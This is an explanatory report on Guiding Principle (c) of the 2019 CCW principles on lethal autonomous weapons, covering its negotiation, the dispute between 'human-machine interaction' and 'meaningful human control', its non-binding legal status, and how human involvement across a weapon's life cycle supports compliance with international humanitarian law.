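# CCW Guiding Principle (c): human-machine interaction in lethal autonomous weapons

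## What does Guiding Principle (c) say, and what force does it have?

Guiding Principle (c) is one of eleven principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in Geneva in November 2019. It concerns human-machine interaction, meaning the ways people shape, direct and supervise a weapon from design to use, and links that interaction to compliance with international law. States added principle (c) in 2019, while the other ten date from 2018.

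### The convention and its expert group

The CCW, which opened for signature in 1981, restricts particular kinds of conventional weapon. The convention itself contains general provisions, and its five protocols cover weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states, formally the High Contracting Parties, took up LAWS in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE first met in November 2017. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin note in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that, despite its name, the group is open to any party to the convention, as well as observer states, international organisations and campaign groups.

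The GGE works by consensus. Its mandate for 2018 was to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus" (United Nations, *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2018). In practice a decision passes only if no state objects, so a single delegation can block it or bargain for a weaker version. In 2019 almost every state wanted the GGE to meet for 30 days over the following two years. Only Russia insisted on 20, citing the convention's poor finances. The GGE was given 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that Russia used the same rule seven years later to keep the word "negotiate" out of a review conference's final report.

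States had no agreed definition of LAWS in 2019. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes them as one or more weapons, joined with other technology into a single working system, that can identify, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. The group reached only provisional consensus on this working description. A person may launch such a weapon, but sensors and software determine what it strikes and when.

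The law that matters most here is international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a conflict may fight. Three of its rules govern attacks. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule on precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take every feasible step to spare civilians. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States restated all three rules for weapons of this kind in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a working paper for the GGE.

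### From ten principles to eleven

The GGE drew up its first list of principles in 2018, under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Paragraph 21 of that year's report, CCW/GGE.1/2018/3, contains ten "Possible Guiding Principles". None of them dealt with human-machine interaction, and (c) was then the principle on accountability that is now (d). Later in the report, the group said it would be useful to keep working towards "shared understandings on the extent and quality of the human-machine interaction". It used a slightly rearranged version of that phrase in the following year's principle. In a statement on the website of its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union welcomed the ten principles and hoped for more, "particularly on human-machine interaction".

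Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the 2019 sessions. The last ended at 03:08 on 22 August, according to Acheson's *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (2019), a campaigner's report that called the outcome disappointing. The group dropped the qualifier "possible" from the guiding principles and added principle (c). The new principle's key term is "interaction" rather than "human control", which most states preferred. The full list of principles is in Annex IV of the GGE's report, CCW/GGE.1/2019/3.

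A GGE can only make recommendations. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records that the group recommended the eleven principles to the High Contracting Parties for endorsement. The Parties endorsed them at their meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019. The principles appear in Annex III of that meeting's report, the United Nations' *Final report* (2019), numbered CCW/MSP/2019/9. The Arms Control Association noted that states adopted the report by consensus after considerable debate, but could not agree at the meeting to start a formal process towards a legal instrument.

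### The text, clause by clause

Principle (c) has two sentences. The first says that human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the potential use of these weapons "is in compliance with applicable international law, in particular IHL". The second is about how to determine the "quality and extent" of the interaction that a given weapon needs.

Principle (c) says that human-machine interaction "may take various forms". It leaves the choice open, with no list of forms and no minimum. An operator who approves each strike interacts with the weapon, and so does a commander who sets its operating area and hours in advance. States needed this latitude to agree. The United Nations summary of the 2019 talks notes divergent views on whether a person must supervise a weapon in real time, and some delegations remarked that many existing weapons do not allow such supervision.

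The interaction can also happen "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon", from design to assessment after use. Taken alone, this clause would permit a state to put all of the human involvement into design and testing and none into the attack. Richard Moyes argued for a limit to that reading in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), a paper from Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that scrutinises weapons. He argued that the mention of operational context in the principle's second sentence implies that at least some interaction has to take place where people can take that context into account. He conceded that this limit is weak, because a state could describe the context as broadly as use "at sea".

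The drafters chose "should" over "must" for (c), although they used "must" in three of the eleven principles: (b) on human responsibility, (d) on accountability and (e) on the legal review of new weapons. Compliance with the law is still compulsory. In another paragraph of the 2019 report, one that the six states later copied into their working paper, the GGE affirmed that the use of these weapons "must be conducted in accordance with applicable international law". The "should" in (c) applies only to the means, as states recommended that armed forces use human-machine interaction to ensure compliance.

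The phrase "potential use" has a diplomatic purpose, since a state can accept it without conceding that such weapons exist or that anyone will ever field them. The principle describes the weapons just as cautiously, as systems "based on emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS, which is the wording of the GGE's own mandate and avoids defining the term. Both phrases leave the principle's scope uncertain. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, Russia argued in 2018 that the group should concern itself with future systems and leave aside existing ones with a high degree of autonomy. A government with that view could endorse (c) and still hold that it does not apply to any weapon it now has.

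The standard of compliance is "applicable international law, in particular IHL". "Applicable" means that the content of the standard depends on the treaties a state has joined and the situation in which it uses the weapon. "In particular" gives IHL priority without excluding other law, which is needed because IHL governs only armed conflict. When police or border guards use a weapon outside a conflict, human rights law is the main restraint, and Article 36 objected that the principles never mention it. The omission reflects a disagreement among delegations in 2019 over whether human rights law was relevant to the group's work at all. The standard also omits ethics. The introduction to the principles refers to "relevant ethical perspectives", but under (c) legality is the only test of whether the interaction is sufficient. Austria, Brazil and Mexico complained in the 2019 debate that the discussion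 of interaction gave too little room to ethical considerations.

The second sentence refers to the "quality and extent" of human-machine interaction. Extent means how much people do and at how many points. Quality is harder to define. Some delegations in 2019 said that control has to be well informed to be effective, and that operators and commanders need a sufficient understanding of the machine and its algorithms. On that view, a person who approves forty targets in a row without knowing how the software chose them interacts with the machine a lot, but the quality of the interaction is poor. The text provides no scale for either dimension and does not name who is to judge, so by default each state judges for itself.

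The principle names two factors for that judgement, the "operational context" and what the weapons system "as a whole" is like and can do. It introduces them with the word "including", so the list is open. The phrase "as a whole" matters because, as the Chair observed in 2019, nearly every weapon is made up of subsystems, some of them sophisticated themselves. A reviewer who looked only at the target-recognition software would miss a communications link that may fail or a warhead too large for the street below. The operational context matters because it can change how much human involvement the same weapon needs. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically may need its crew only to switch it on and watch when it is on a warship in empty ocean, but it needs a good deal more from them when it is mounted beside a civilian airport.

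### Responsibility under principle (b)

Principle (c) is easier to understand alongside (b), which it directly follows. Under (b), "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States added that this holds across the weapon's entire life cycle. Principle (b) thus establishes who is responsible for an attack, but not what that person has to know or do beforehand, which (c) addresses.

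Article 36 described how a military could formally satisfy (b) without adequate human-machine interaction. It could authorise a weapon to operate with so much latitude that the commander who launches it remains accountable on paper, through the chain of command, yet could not reasonably have foreseen or shaped what it did. Accountability has not passed to the machine, but the commander is blamed for an outcome that nobody really decided. Article 36 feared that armed forces would gradually accept this arrangement, with responsibility spread so widely through the organisation that nobody holds it. Adequate interaction is the obvious remedy, so Article 36 saw the link to (b) as a strength of (c).

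In the same commentary, Article 36 argues that the rule of proportionality binds the people who attack, not machines. This correction applies to critics of autonomous weapons as much as to their defenders. Campaigners often object that machines cannot apply the rule, which implies that the duty to apply it belongs to machines. A better objection is that a person may be unable to make the proportionality judgement if the weapon will choose the target, time and place after the person has stopped paying attention.

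### How critics and the Red Cross received it

Article 36 reviewed all eleven principles and liked few of them. It found that (a), on the continued application of IHL, adds nothing, since no state had ever argued the contrary, and that (e) merely repeats an existing treaty obligation. It described (h), on the use of new technology to uphold the law, as a political counter to criticism of such weapons, and (k), in which the CCW affirms its own suitability, as "a flat note of insecurity". It was kinder to (c), which links human-machine interaction to legal compliance and recognises that both context and technology affect how much interaction is necessary. But it found little guidance in (c) on what the interaction should consist of, and judged the principle a useful addition "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

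The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role as guardian of IHL, was more positive in its statement to the November meeting, *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019). It welcomed the GGE's conclusions and singled out the additional principle. It then asked states for a common understanding of the elements of human control that law and ethics require, something (c) does not provide. The ICRC argued that existing IHL already constrains autonomy, because combatants must remain able to make judgements specific to the context of each attack, but that the rules "do not provide all the answers". The open questions it listed included what limits to place on a weapon's tasks and on the duration and area of its operation, and whether a supervisor must be able to switch it off.

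The two organisations differ more in tone than in substance. Both valued the link between interaction and law, and neither thought that a commander or a weapons engineer could derive a concrete limit from the principle. The wording supports their view, because every term in (c) that might have set a threshold depends on either the applicable law or the circumstances.

### Legal status

Principle (c) is a political commitment and creates no treaty obligation. New law under the CCW takes the form of a protocol, which binds only states that consent to it, and no state has ratified the Guiding Principles. According to their introduction, the principles are to guide "the continued work of the Group", and states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

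Governments' later actions fit this reading. In 2019 some states still wanted a treaty, while others proposed a non-binding declaration "possibly based on the Guiding Principles", which would have made little sense if the principles had already been law. France and Germany presented the same eleven principles as a political declaration through a grouping called the Alliance for Multilateralism. Article 36 remarked that this let the two governments present unchanged content as the declaration they had promised. The European Union only encouraged states to take the original ten principles into account in national policy. When the six states reproduced (c) in 2022, they placed it under the heading of good practices.

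The argument for giving (c) indirect legal weight is weak. Treaty interpreters may consider what the parties to a treaty later agree about its meaning, and a text adopted by consensus is some evidence of how governments understand their duties. But the "without prejudice" clause undermines this argument, and the parties to the CCW are not the same states as the parties to the main IHL treaties.

States remain fully bound by the law to which (c) refers. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions were already binding before 2019, under both custom and treaty. The GGE's 2022 report, which Digital Watch quotes, confirms that "every internationally wrongful act of a State" entails that state's responsibility, including acts that involve these weapons.

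Suppose a state launches an unsupervised munition that searches a district for military trucks, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. Other governments could not accuse the state of breaching (c), either for the missing supervisor or for ignoring the operational context. They could complain diplomatically that it had disregarded a text it had endorsed, but they would have no legal remedy. They could, however, accuse it of breaking IHL if its commanders had failed to take feasible precautions, for instance by launching the munition without finding out whether its sensors could tell a bus from a truck. If the state is a party to Additional Protocol I, they could also ask whether it had carried out the legal review of new weapons that the 1977 treaty requires. The limited human involvement would matter in such a case as evidence that the commanders had neglected a duty they already had. If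 the munition had hit only military trucks, in an attack that met all three rules, the absence of a supervisor would not by itself have breached IHL. It would not have breached the wording of (c) either, because the principle sets no minimum level of interaction.

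## Why does it say "interaction" and not "meaningful human control"?

Principle (c) refers to "human-machine interaction" because the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom would not accept "human control", the term most states wanted, and the GGE could adopt nothing over their objection. "Interaction" was familiar from the group's earlier work and committed no state to a particular degree of control. The dispute was also about substance, since some states cared only that attacks be lawful, while others thought a person must control an attack even if a machine could carry it out lawfully alone.

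### Where the phrase came from

The organisation Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on British policy. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 wanted them to explain what that meant. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 article *Filling the Empty Box*, Article 36 argued that international law requires such control over individual attacks. A general does not control each attack just by approving the weapon for service or the campaign in which it will be used.

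Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the adjective "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They started from two cases they expected most people to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, with no real awareness of what is happening. That person has control in a literal sense, so Roff and Moyes needed a word to exclude the second case.

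Elizabeth Minor and Moyes later described the problem more technically in a chapter of *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published in 2020 by FUNAG, a foundation of Brazil's foreign ministry. The weapons at issue apply force when sensor data match a stored "target profile", such as the weight that sets off a landmine or the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle. The commander cannot know exactly when, where or against what the weapon will fire, and this uncertainty grows the longer the weapon operates. Meaningful control means keeping the uncertainty small enough for the commander to make a real decision about each attack.

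The phrase spread quickly once the CCW talks began in 2014. Amoroso and Tamburrini say it appealed because it was simple and ambiguous, and because it let diplomats avoid the question of where automation ends and autonomy begins. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of these weapons (selecting and engaging targets). Yoshida (2020), in *Recent Trends in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists the need for such control among the points agreed at the 2016 expert meeting. That overstates the consensus, since some delegations still questioned in 2019 whether the concept was useful.

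The phrase also had much wider support than a ban. Acheson (2019), in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, counted 29 states in favour of prohibition by August 2019, but said the "vast majority" of governments favoured meaningful human control.

### The American and Russian alternatives

The United States had its own standard before Article 36 published its paper. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this requirement when it revised the directive in January 2023. The directive also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and a clear interface. Senior officials must review weapons that use autonomy in new ways, both before formal development and before fielding.

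Amanda Wall, a State Department lawyer on the US delegation, explained the objection to "human control" at the Rio seminar in February 2020. She said the key issue for the United States is whether a weapon carries out the intent of the people using it, and that control is only one way to achieve this, and sometimes a poor one. She gave the example of a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot has less control for a few seconds, but the aircraft does what the pilot wants.

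Wall also described an operator who reflexively presses whatever button the system recommends. She argued that such a person exercises control but no judgement. Roff and Moyes used almost the same case to explain why control has to be meaningful, so the two sides agreed that the operator's involvement was inadequate but disagreed about what to call the missing element.

A difference of substance remains, however. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019), which Mary Wareham delivered for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, preferred "control" because it covers both judgement and action. Under the American standard, a commander may make the judgement before launch and then have no way to act on second thoughts. Wall conceded part of the point, saying that if circumstances change significantly after the commander authorises a target,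 the eventual strike may no longer be one the commander intended.

Russia objected more to a common standard than to the words. The Russian Federation's *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019), a working paper for the March session, called human control "an important limiting factor". Russia wanted an operator or an "upper-level control system" to be able to change how a weapon operates or deactivate it, although an upper-level system does not clearly require a person. But it insisted that the forms and methods of control remain "at the discretion of States". It also defined the weapons under discussion as operating "without any involvement of the operator", which is hard to reconcile with an operator who can intervene.

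### How "control" dropped out in 2019

The GGE had used the term "human-machine interaction" since its first session. Yoshida, who attended for Japan in 2017 and 2018 and as an academic in 2019, notes that the group agreed in 2017 on the need to assess aspects of such interaction. The phrase also appeared in the titles of an agenda item and a 2018 American working paper. So by 2019 delegations had at least accepted it as the name of a topic.

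During a dispute over procedure on the first morning of the March session, one proposal was to shorten the discussion of the human element, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). In that discussion, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, most states still spoke of human control. Australia and the United States objected that people understood "control" in different and even contradictory ways. The United States wanted "human judgement", while Australia offered a "system of control", its name for the procedures through which people direct its armed forces from the design of a weapon to its use.

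Several states, including Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, looked for a compromise. Between them they suggested human responsibility, intervention, supervision, involvement and authority, as well as the "type and degree of human-machine interaction". The last is closest to the wording of (c), but Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin do not say which state proposed it.

Gjorgjinski, the Chair, circulated draft conclusions between the sessions. According to his United Nations summary, he arranged them in May as sub-points under the existing principles, and in June suggested that some might become new principles. This is the earliest clear sign of an eleventh principle, but the summary does not identify which points he meant or who had asked for them. Yoshida writes that (c) was agreed in March and that the principle on the CCW's suitability was the one added in August. This is probably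 a mistake, since Article 36 (2019) identified (c) as the only new paragraph.

More detailed accounts survive from August, when the Chair issued several further drafts. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from 9, 19, 21 and 22 August. On 15 August, Wareham complained that weaker terms, including "human machine interaction", were gradually replacing "human control". Four days later, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign member, told delegates in its *Statement at Informal Consultations of the August 2019 CCW GGE on LAWS* (2019) that the current draft did not mention human control.

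The term briefly returned in a new draft that the Chair issued that evening. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2019), Wareham welcomed a reference to human control in paragraph 24(d), which was part of the recommendations, not the guiding principles. Acheson (2019) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 6* that the draft gave the GGE the next two years to reach common understandings of human control. Russia had stayed away from the informal consultations. When formal talks resumed on 20 August, it tried to delete every reference to human control, five months after using the phrase in its own paper.

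The final negotiations began at four in the afternoon on 21 August and lasted eleven hours. Acheson reports that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to any mention of human control, particularly in the new principle, but allowed "consideration of the human element" elsewhere in the report. France's position was surprising because its armed forces minister had said that year that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine beyond "any form of human control". Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore the term and failed. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute the removal to American insistence and note that earlier GGE reports had used the term.

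Acheson also blamed the Chair. When some delegations attacked the passages on legal reviews of weapons, he kept them, saying they had wide support, but human control had wide support too. Acheson is a campaigner, not a neutral witness, but the Chair rarely named states in his own summary, so there is little to check this account against. Neither source shows who drafted principle (c), who chose "interaction", or whether any version of it contained the word "control".

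Everyone could accept "interaction" because the word sets no minimum of human involvement. Elsewhere in the report, according to Yoshida's summary, the GGE called for more clarity on the type and degree of human-machine interaction, including elements of control and judgement. "Interaction" therefore covered both rival terms, "control" and "judgement", and no delegation had to abandon its own.

States later described the compromise in different ways. In a 2020 working paper, reprinted in the FUNAG volume, Brazil wrote that human-machine interaction, "including human control", should be the cornerstone of the GGE's work. Wall presented the same concept as a way to carry out commanders' intent. The clause that interaction "may take various forms" also suited Russia, which wanted each state to choose its own form. On the last night, the United States had offered to discuss human control in future,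 which may have made the outcome easier for the other side to accept.

### Control as a means or as a requirement

Wall argued that the concept of human control "mistakes the 'means' for the 'ends'". She said the CCW's existing protocols aim to ensure that people use weapons lawfully, not to increase human control as such. On this view, a weapon that reliably complies with IHL needs only as much control as it takes to keep it reliable. Russia argued in its March paper that autonomous weapons could reduce unintended strikes on civilians, because they would avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. If that is true, a rule requiring closer human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

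Merel Ekelhof, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, said in Rio that most participants in the CCW talks justified human involvement by the need to comply with existing law. She added that it was still controversial whether states should aim for a higher standard. Those who want one usually appeal to accountability, human dignity and the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL that refers to humanity and public conscience.

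Bonnie Docherty made the argument from accountability in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. She argued that it would be difficult and unfair to extend this liability to a machine's unforeseeable actions. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that everyone from the manufacturer to the operator could point to their own limited role, and that a court might find that nobody had the mental state a war crime requires.

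Wall replied that people remain responsible whatever weapon they use, just as a killer is responsible whether he uses a knife or a gun. This is true of the decision to launch an autonomous weapon. But a knife does not select its victim, so the comparison does not address Docherty's case, in which the commander could not foresee the machine's choice. Even so, accountability is only a limited argument for making control an independent requirement. It matters most when an attack has gone wrong, and would be a weak reason to demand more control over a weapon whose attacks were always lawful.

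The argument from dignity applies even to a weapon that makes no mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people who face an autonomous weapon, soldiers included, cannot appeal to the shared humanity of whoever is attacking them. The ICRC expressed a similar concern in March 2019, when it listed the loss of human agency and the diffusion of moral responsibility separately from the problem of complying with IHL. Minor and Moyes argue that using a sensor to trigger force when it detects a person treats that person as an object. They conclude that states should prohibit such anti-personnel systems, even if users can control them effectively. Their version of the argument therefore supports a ban on certain weapons more directly than it supports a standard of control.

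One difficulty for the dignity argument is that soldiers already kill people they have never seen. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not consider the humanity of each person in it. A defender could answer that somebody at least chose that trench at that moment, whereas an autonomous weapon may select both the victim and the moment. But then the argument depends on how much the commander decided in advance, and it would apply weakly to an autonomous weapon confined to one trench for a few minutes.

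The Martens Clause could turn these moral concerns into legal ones. Where no treaty rule covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, and now appears in Additional Protocol I, among other treaties. Docherty argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate the principles of humanity because they cannot feel compassion, and that widespread opposition among experts and the public shows they offend public conscience.

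Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On a modest reading, it means only that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty prohibits it. On a stronger reading, humanity and public conscience are independent legal tests, and a weapon can fail them without violating any other rule. Docherty's argument needs something close to the stronger reading. She would also have to show what the public conscience is on a question that divides governments.

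The wording of (c) favours the view that human control is a means of complying with the law. Its first sentence names one purpose for interaction, compliance with the law, and both factors named in the second are practical. In (b) the same states wrote that human responsibility "must be retained", and they could have written the same of control if they had agreed to require it for its own sake. But (c) does not exclude the other view, because it never describes compliance as the only reason for human involvement and its list of factors is open. The Martens Clause is also part of IHL. If the strong reading of that clause is correct, an attack without human control could be unlawful even when the weapon distinguishes perfectly between soldiers and civilians, and (c) would then require human control as part of complying with the law.

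### Is "meaningful" too vague to apply?

Wall complained, fairly, that the GGE had heard almost as many descriptions of human control as there were delegations. An officer ordered to maintain "meaningful human control" would not know whether a munition could search for targets for ten minutes or ten hours. The American directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise, but American officials can interpret it themselves as they review each weapon, while a treaty would need a meaning that rival governments share.

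Docherty thought states could settle the definition during negotiations. She suggested it might include enough time for people to deliberate and act, enough information about the context and how the machine selects targets, and predictable, reliable and transparent technology. This list gives negotiators topics to discuss but doesn't specify how much time or information is enough.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a philosophical theory of moral responsibility, on which people control their actions if they respond to reasons and if the process that produces the actions is their own. Their definition has two conditions, and a system must meet both:

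- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands, or is in a position to understand, both its capabilities and possible effects and their own moral responsibility for them.

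Suppose a commander sends a munition to destroy radar stations and would call off any strike that endangered a hospital. The munition fails the tracking condition if it would fire at a radar beside a hospital, even with an operator watching. If it would hold fire, but nobody involved understood how it might behave near a hospital, it fails the tracing condition. Control in this sense does not require anyone to steer the weapon, which answers part of Wall's objection. It is also stricter than her standard, because a weapon that carried out a commander's criminal intent would not be responding to the relevant moral reasons. The definition is hard to apply in practice because engineers would need to show how a system responds to reasons in situations they have not tested, and the two conditions set no threshold for how much evidence is enough.

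Amoroso and Tamburrini's solution is closer to a set of military regulations. They admit that the requirement for meaningful human control was "little more than an empty box" and blame the search for one formula to cover every weapon. They think a Dutch proposal that commanders could exercise control at the planning stage was too permissive, because conditions may change while a weapon is still searching for targets. They also think that requiring the same close control over every weapon would be too strict for a system that only shoots down rockets. They therefore adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and make the two strictest the default.

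| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | The program suggests targets and a person chooses one | By default |
| L3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | For targets already chosen during planning; as a minimum, against people in structured settings without civilians |
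| L4 | The program selects and attacks while a supervisor can abort | For purely defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome |
| L5 | The program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation | No exception proposed |

Any use of L3 or below would need an internationally agreed exception in the form of an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part prescribes the level of control. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm always counts in favour of L1 or L2, because it makes the weapon less predictable. Principle (c) resembles such a rule, but it does not prescribe a level of control.

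This scheme is much easier to apply than the phrase alone, though it moves some of the disagreement to the exceptions. Governments would have to agree on what counts as purely defensive, and the same weapon can be defensive in one use but not in another. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of scientists, compared a system that fires at incoming munitions with one that fires back at their source. In the first case, according to iPRAW, good design and continued supervision could be enough. Before a counterattack, somebody has to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement, even though the system performs the same function in both cases.

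Supervision at L4 also has to work in practice. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2019) said that a supervisor needs enough time to intervene and a communication link or physical controls to do so. It warned that even then, supervisors may trust the machine too much or lose track of the situation. A crew with only seconds to stop a rocket could meet the wording of L4 but still have little chance to correct a mistake.

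## What must the interaction achieve for an attack to be lawful?

Human-machine interaction has to let people foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, keep its effects within the limits of international humanitarian law (IHL), and trace those effects to whoever is responsible. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac derived these three conditions from existing rules in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They concluded that using a weapon would be unlawful if nobody can limit its effects as IHL requires, and most likely unlawful if nobody can sufficiently foresee them. If nobody can trace the effects, no court could assign responsibility for a violation.

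The study found no general answer in IHL to how much human-machine interaction a lawful attack requires. Governments and lawyers disagree over whether IHL is concerned only with effects or also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. Boulanin and colleagues broke the disagreement down into who must do what, when and where. They asked whether the decision to attack is the responsibility of one commander or the combined contributions of several people, and whether a machine may make any of the value judgements the law requires. They also asked how long before a strike, and over how large an area, a person's evaluation can remain valid. A later SIPRI report, which followed an expert workshop in November 2022, still described the interpretation of the rules as unclear or disputed in some respects.

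### From design to assessment after use

In 2018 the GGE discussed human involvement as a series of "touchpoints", the stages at which people can influence what a weapon does. The Chair's first diagram, which delegates nicknamed the "sunrise", showed four: research and development, testing, deployment and command, and use or abort. The United Kingdom then submitted a working paper on touchpoints in weapon development and targeting. *Human control for human rights* (Acheson, 2018) reports that the UK paper added national policies at the beginning of the series and damage assessment and lessons learned at the end. The GGE's final list of six touchpoints also starts with political direction before development and ends with assessment after use.

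Some delegations argued that spreading control across these stages does not dilute responsibility, because people are accountable at each one. That is true only if each person's duties are clear.

During **design**, engineers decide which objects the weapon will recognise as targets and whether anyone can interrupt it. The choice of targets mainly serves the rule of distinction, and the ability to interrupt mainly serves the rule on precautions. If the engineers leave out an abort link, later commanders will not be able to interrupt the weapon.

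**Testing** shows how often the weapon makes mistakes, and in what conditions. Commanders need this information for all three rules on attacks, since they can't estimate civilian harm without it. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). A program might identify 99 of 100 test images correctly while its engineers can't predict which kind of image it will get wrong. Machine learning makes such failures harder to predict, because even the developers often can't explain how the software reached its output.

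Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to conduct a **legal review** of a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires.

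Knut Dörmann, then the ICRC's chief legal officer, told the GGE in 2018 that autonomous weapons complicate these reviews because states have to decide when a modified weapon needs a new review, which criteria to apply, how to find enough expertise, and what to do about uncertainty. The first problem is especially difficult for software that keeps learning after approval, since the weapon in use may no longer behave like the one the lawyers examined. Article 36 of the Protocol gives no guidance on how to conduct a review, and outsiders can hardly judge the quality of reviews because states publish so few. Some in the GGE worried that verifying reviews would interfere in national affairs.

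The organisation Article 36 proposed a stricter test in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), which considers how national reviews could also evaluate a weapon's capacity for meaningful human control. The British government prefers to exchange experience, and its later statement to the GGE, *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures*, called for states to collect and share good practices for applying IHL. Neither proposal would let reviewers approve an attack in advance, because they can judge a weapon only in its expected uses. The commander still has to judge the conditions at the place and time of the attack.

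**Training** helps people follow the rule on precautions, because they cannot take sensible precautions with a weapon they do not understand. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little. She argues that an interface (the screens and controls between operator and weapon) gives operators effective control only if it is usable and they are well trained. If the software keeps learning, operators need further training, since what they learned about it may go out of date.

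In **mission planning**, the commander chooses the type of target, the area and the hours of operation, finds out where civilians are, and judges whether the expected harm would be proportionate. Important operations already go through elaborate planning, such as NATO's six-phase process for deliberate targeting, which Merel Ekelhof presented at a GGE side event (Digital Watch, *The human-machine relationship*, 2018). IHL also forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. This arguably limits how large an area a commander may assign to an autonomous weapon as one target.

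**Supervision** during the attack helps attackers comply with the part of the rule on precautions that requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. **Assessment after use** supports the rules on state and individual responsibility. Investigators have to establish what the weapon hit and why, so delegations in 2018 suggested that its actions might need to be recordable, auditable or explainable. Commanders should also use the results to plan the next attack, since a commander who knows that the weapon has mistaken tractors for tanks can no longer call that error unforeseeable.

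### Three kinds of control

A joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC (2020) grouped the practical measures into three kinds. People can limit the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target it may attack. They can limit the environment, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also supervise the weapon during use and intervene. According to Puscas, the Chair's summary of the 2020 GGE session used a similar classification.

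The 2020 report uses "human-machine interaction" only for the third kind, but in principle (c) the term covers all three because it extends to every stage of the weapon's life cycle.

Real weapons combine the three in different proportions. Delegations gave the GGE four examples in 2018, according to the United Nations report. A defence system against rockets and mortars relied on automation for speed, but an operator could intervene. In a mine-clearing system, underwater vehicles found and disabled mines on their own, but an operator on a mother ship could abort the mission. An underwater vessel still in development depended more on its parameters. It would compare sonar signals with a register of ships and withhold or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian vessel. The fourth, an anti-tank munition, let a person choose only the target area.

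Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* reports how Anja Dahlmann of iPRAW described "boxed autonomy", the scenario with the least human control. People put all safeguards in place and gather all information in advance, and the machine follows preset instructions if it detects a problem. Nobody has an immediate understanding of the situation when the machine strikes.

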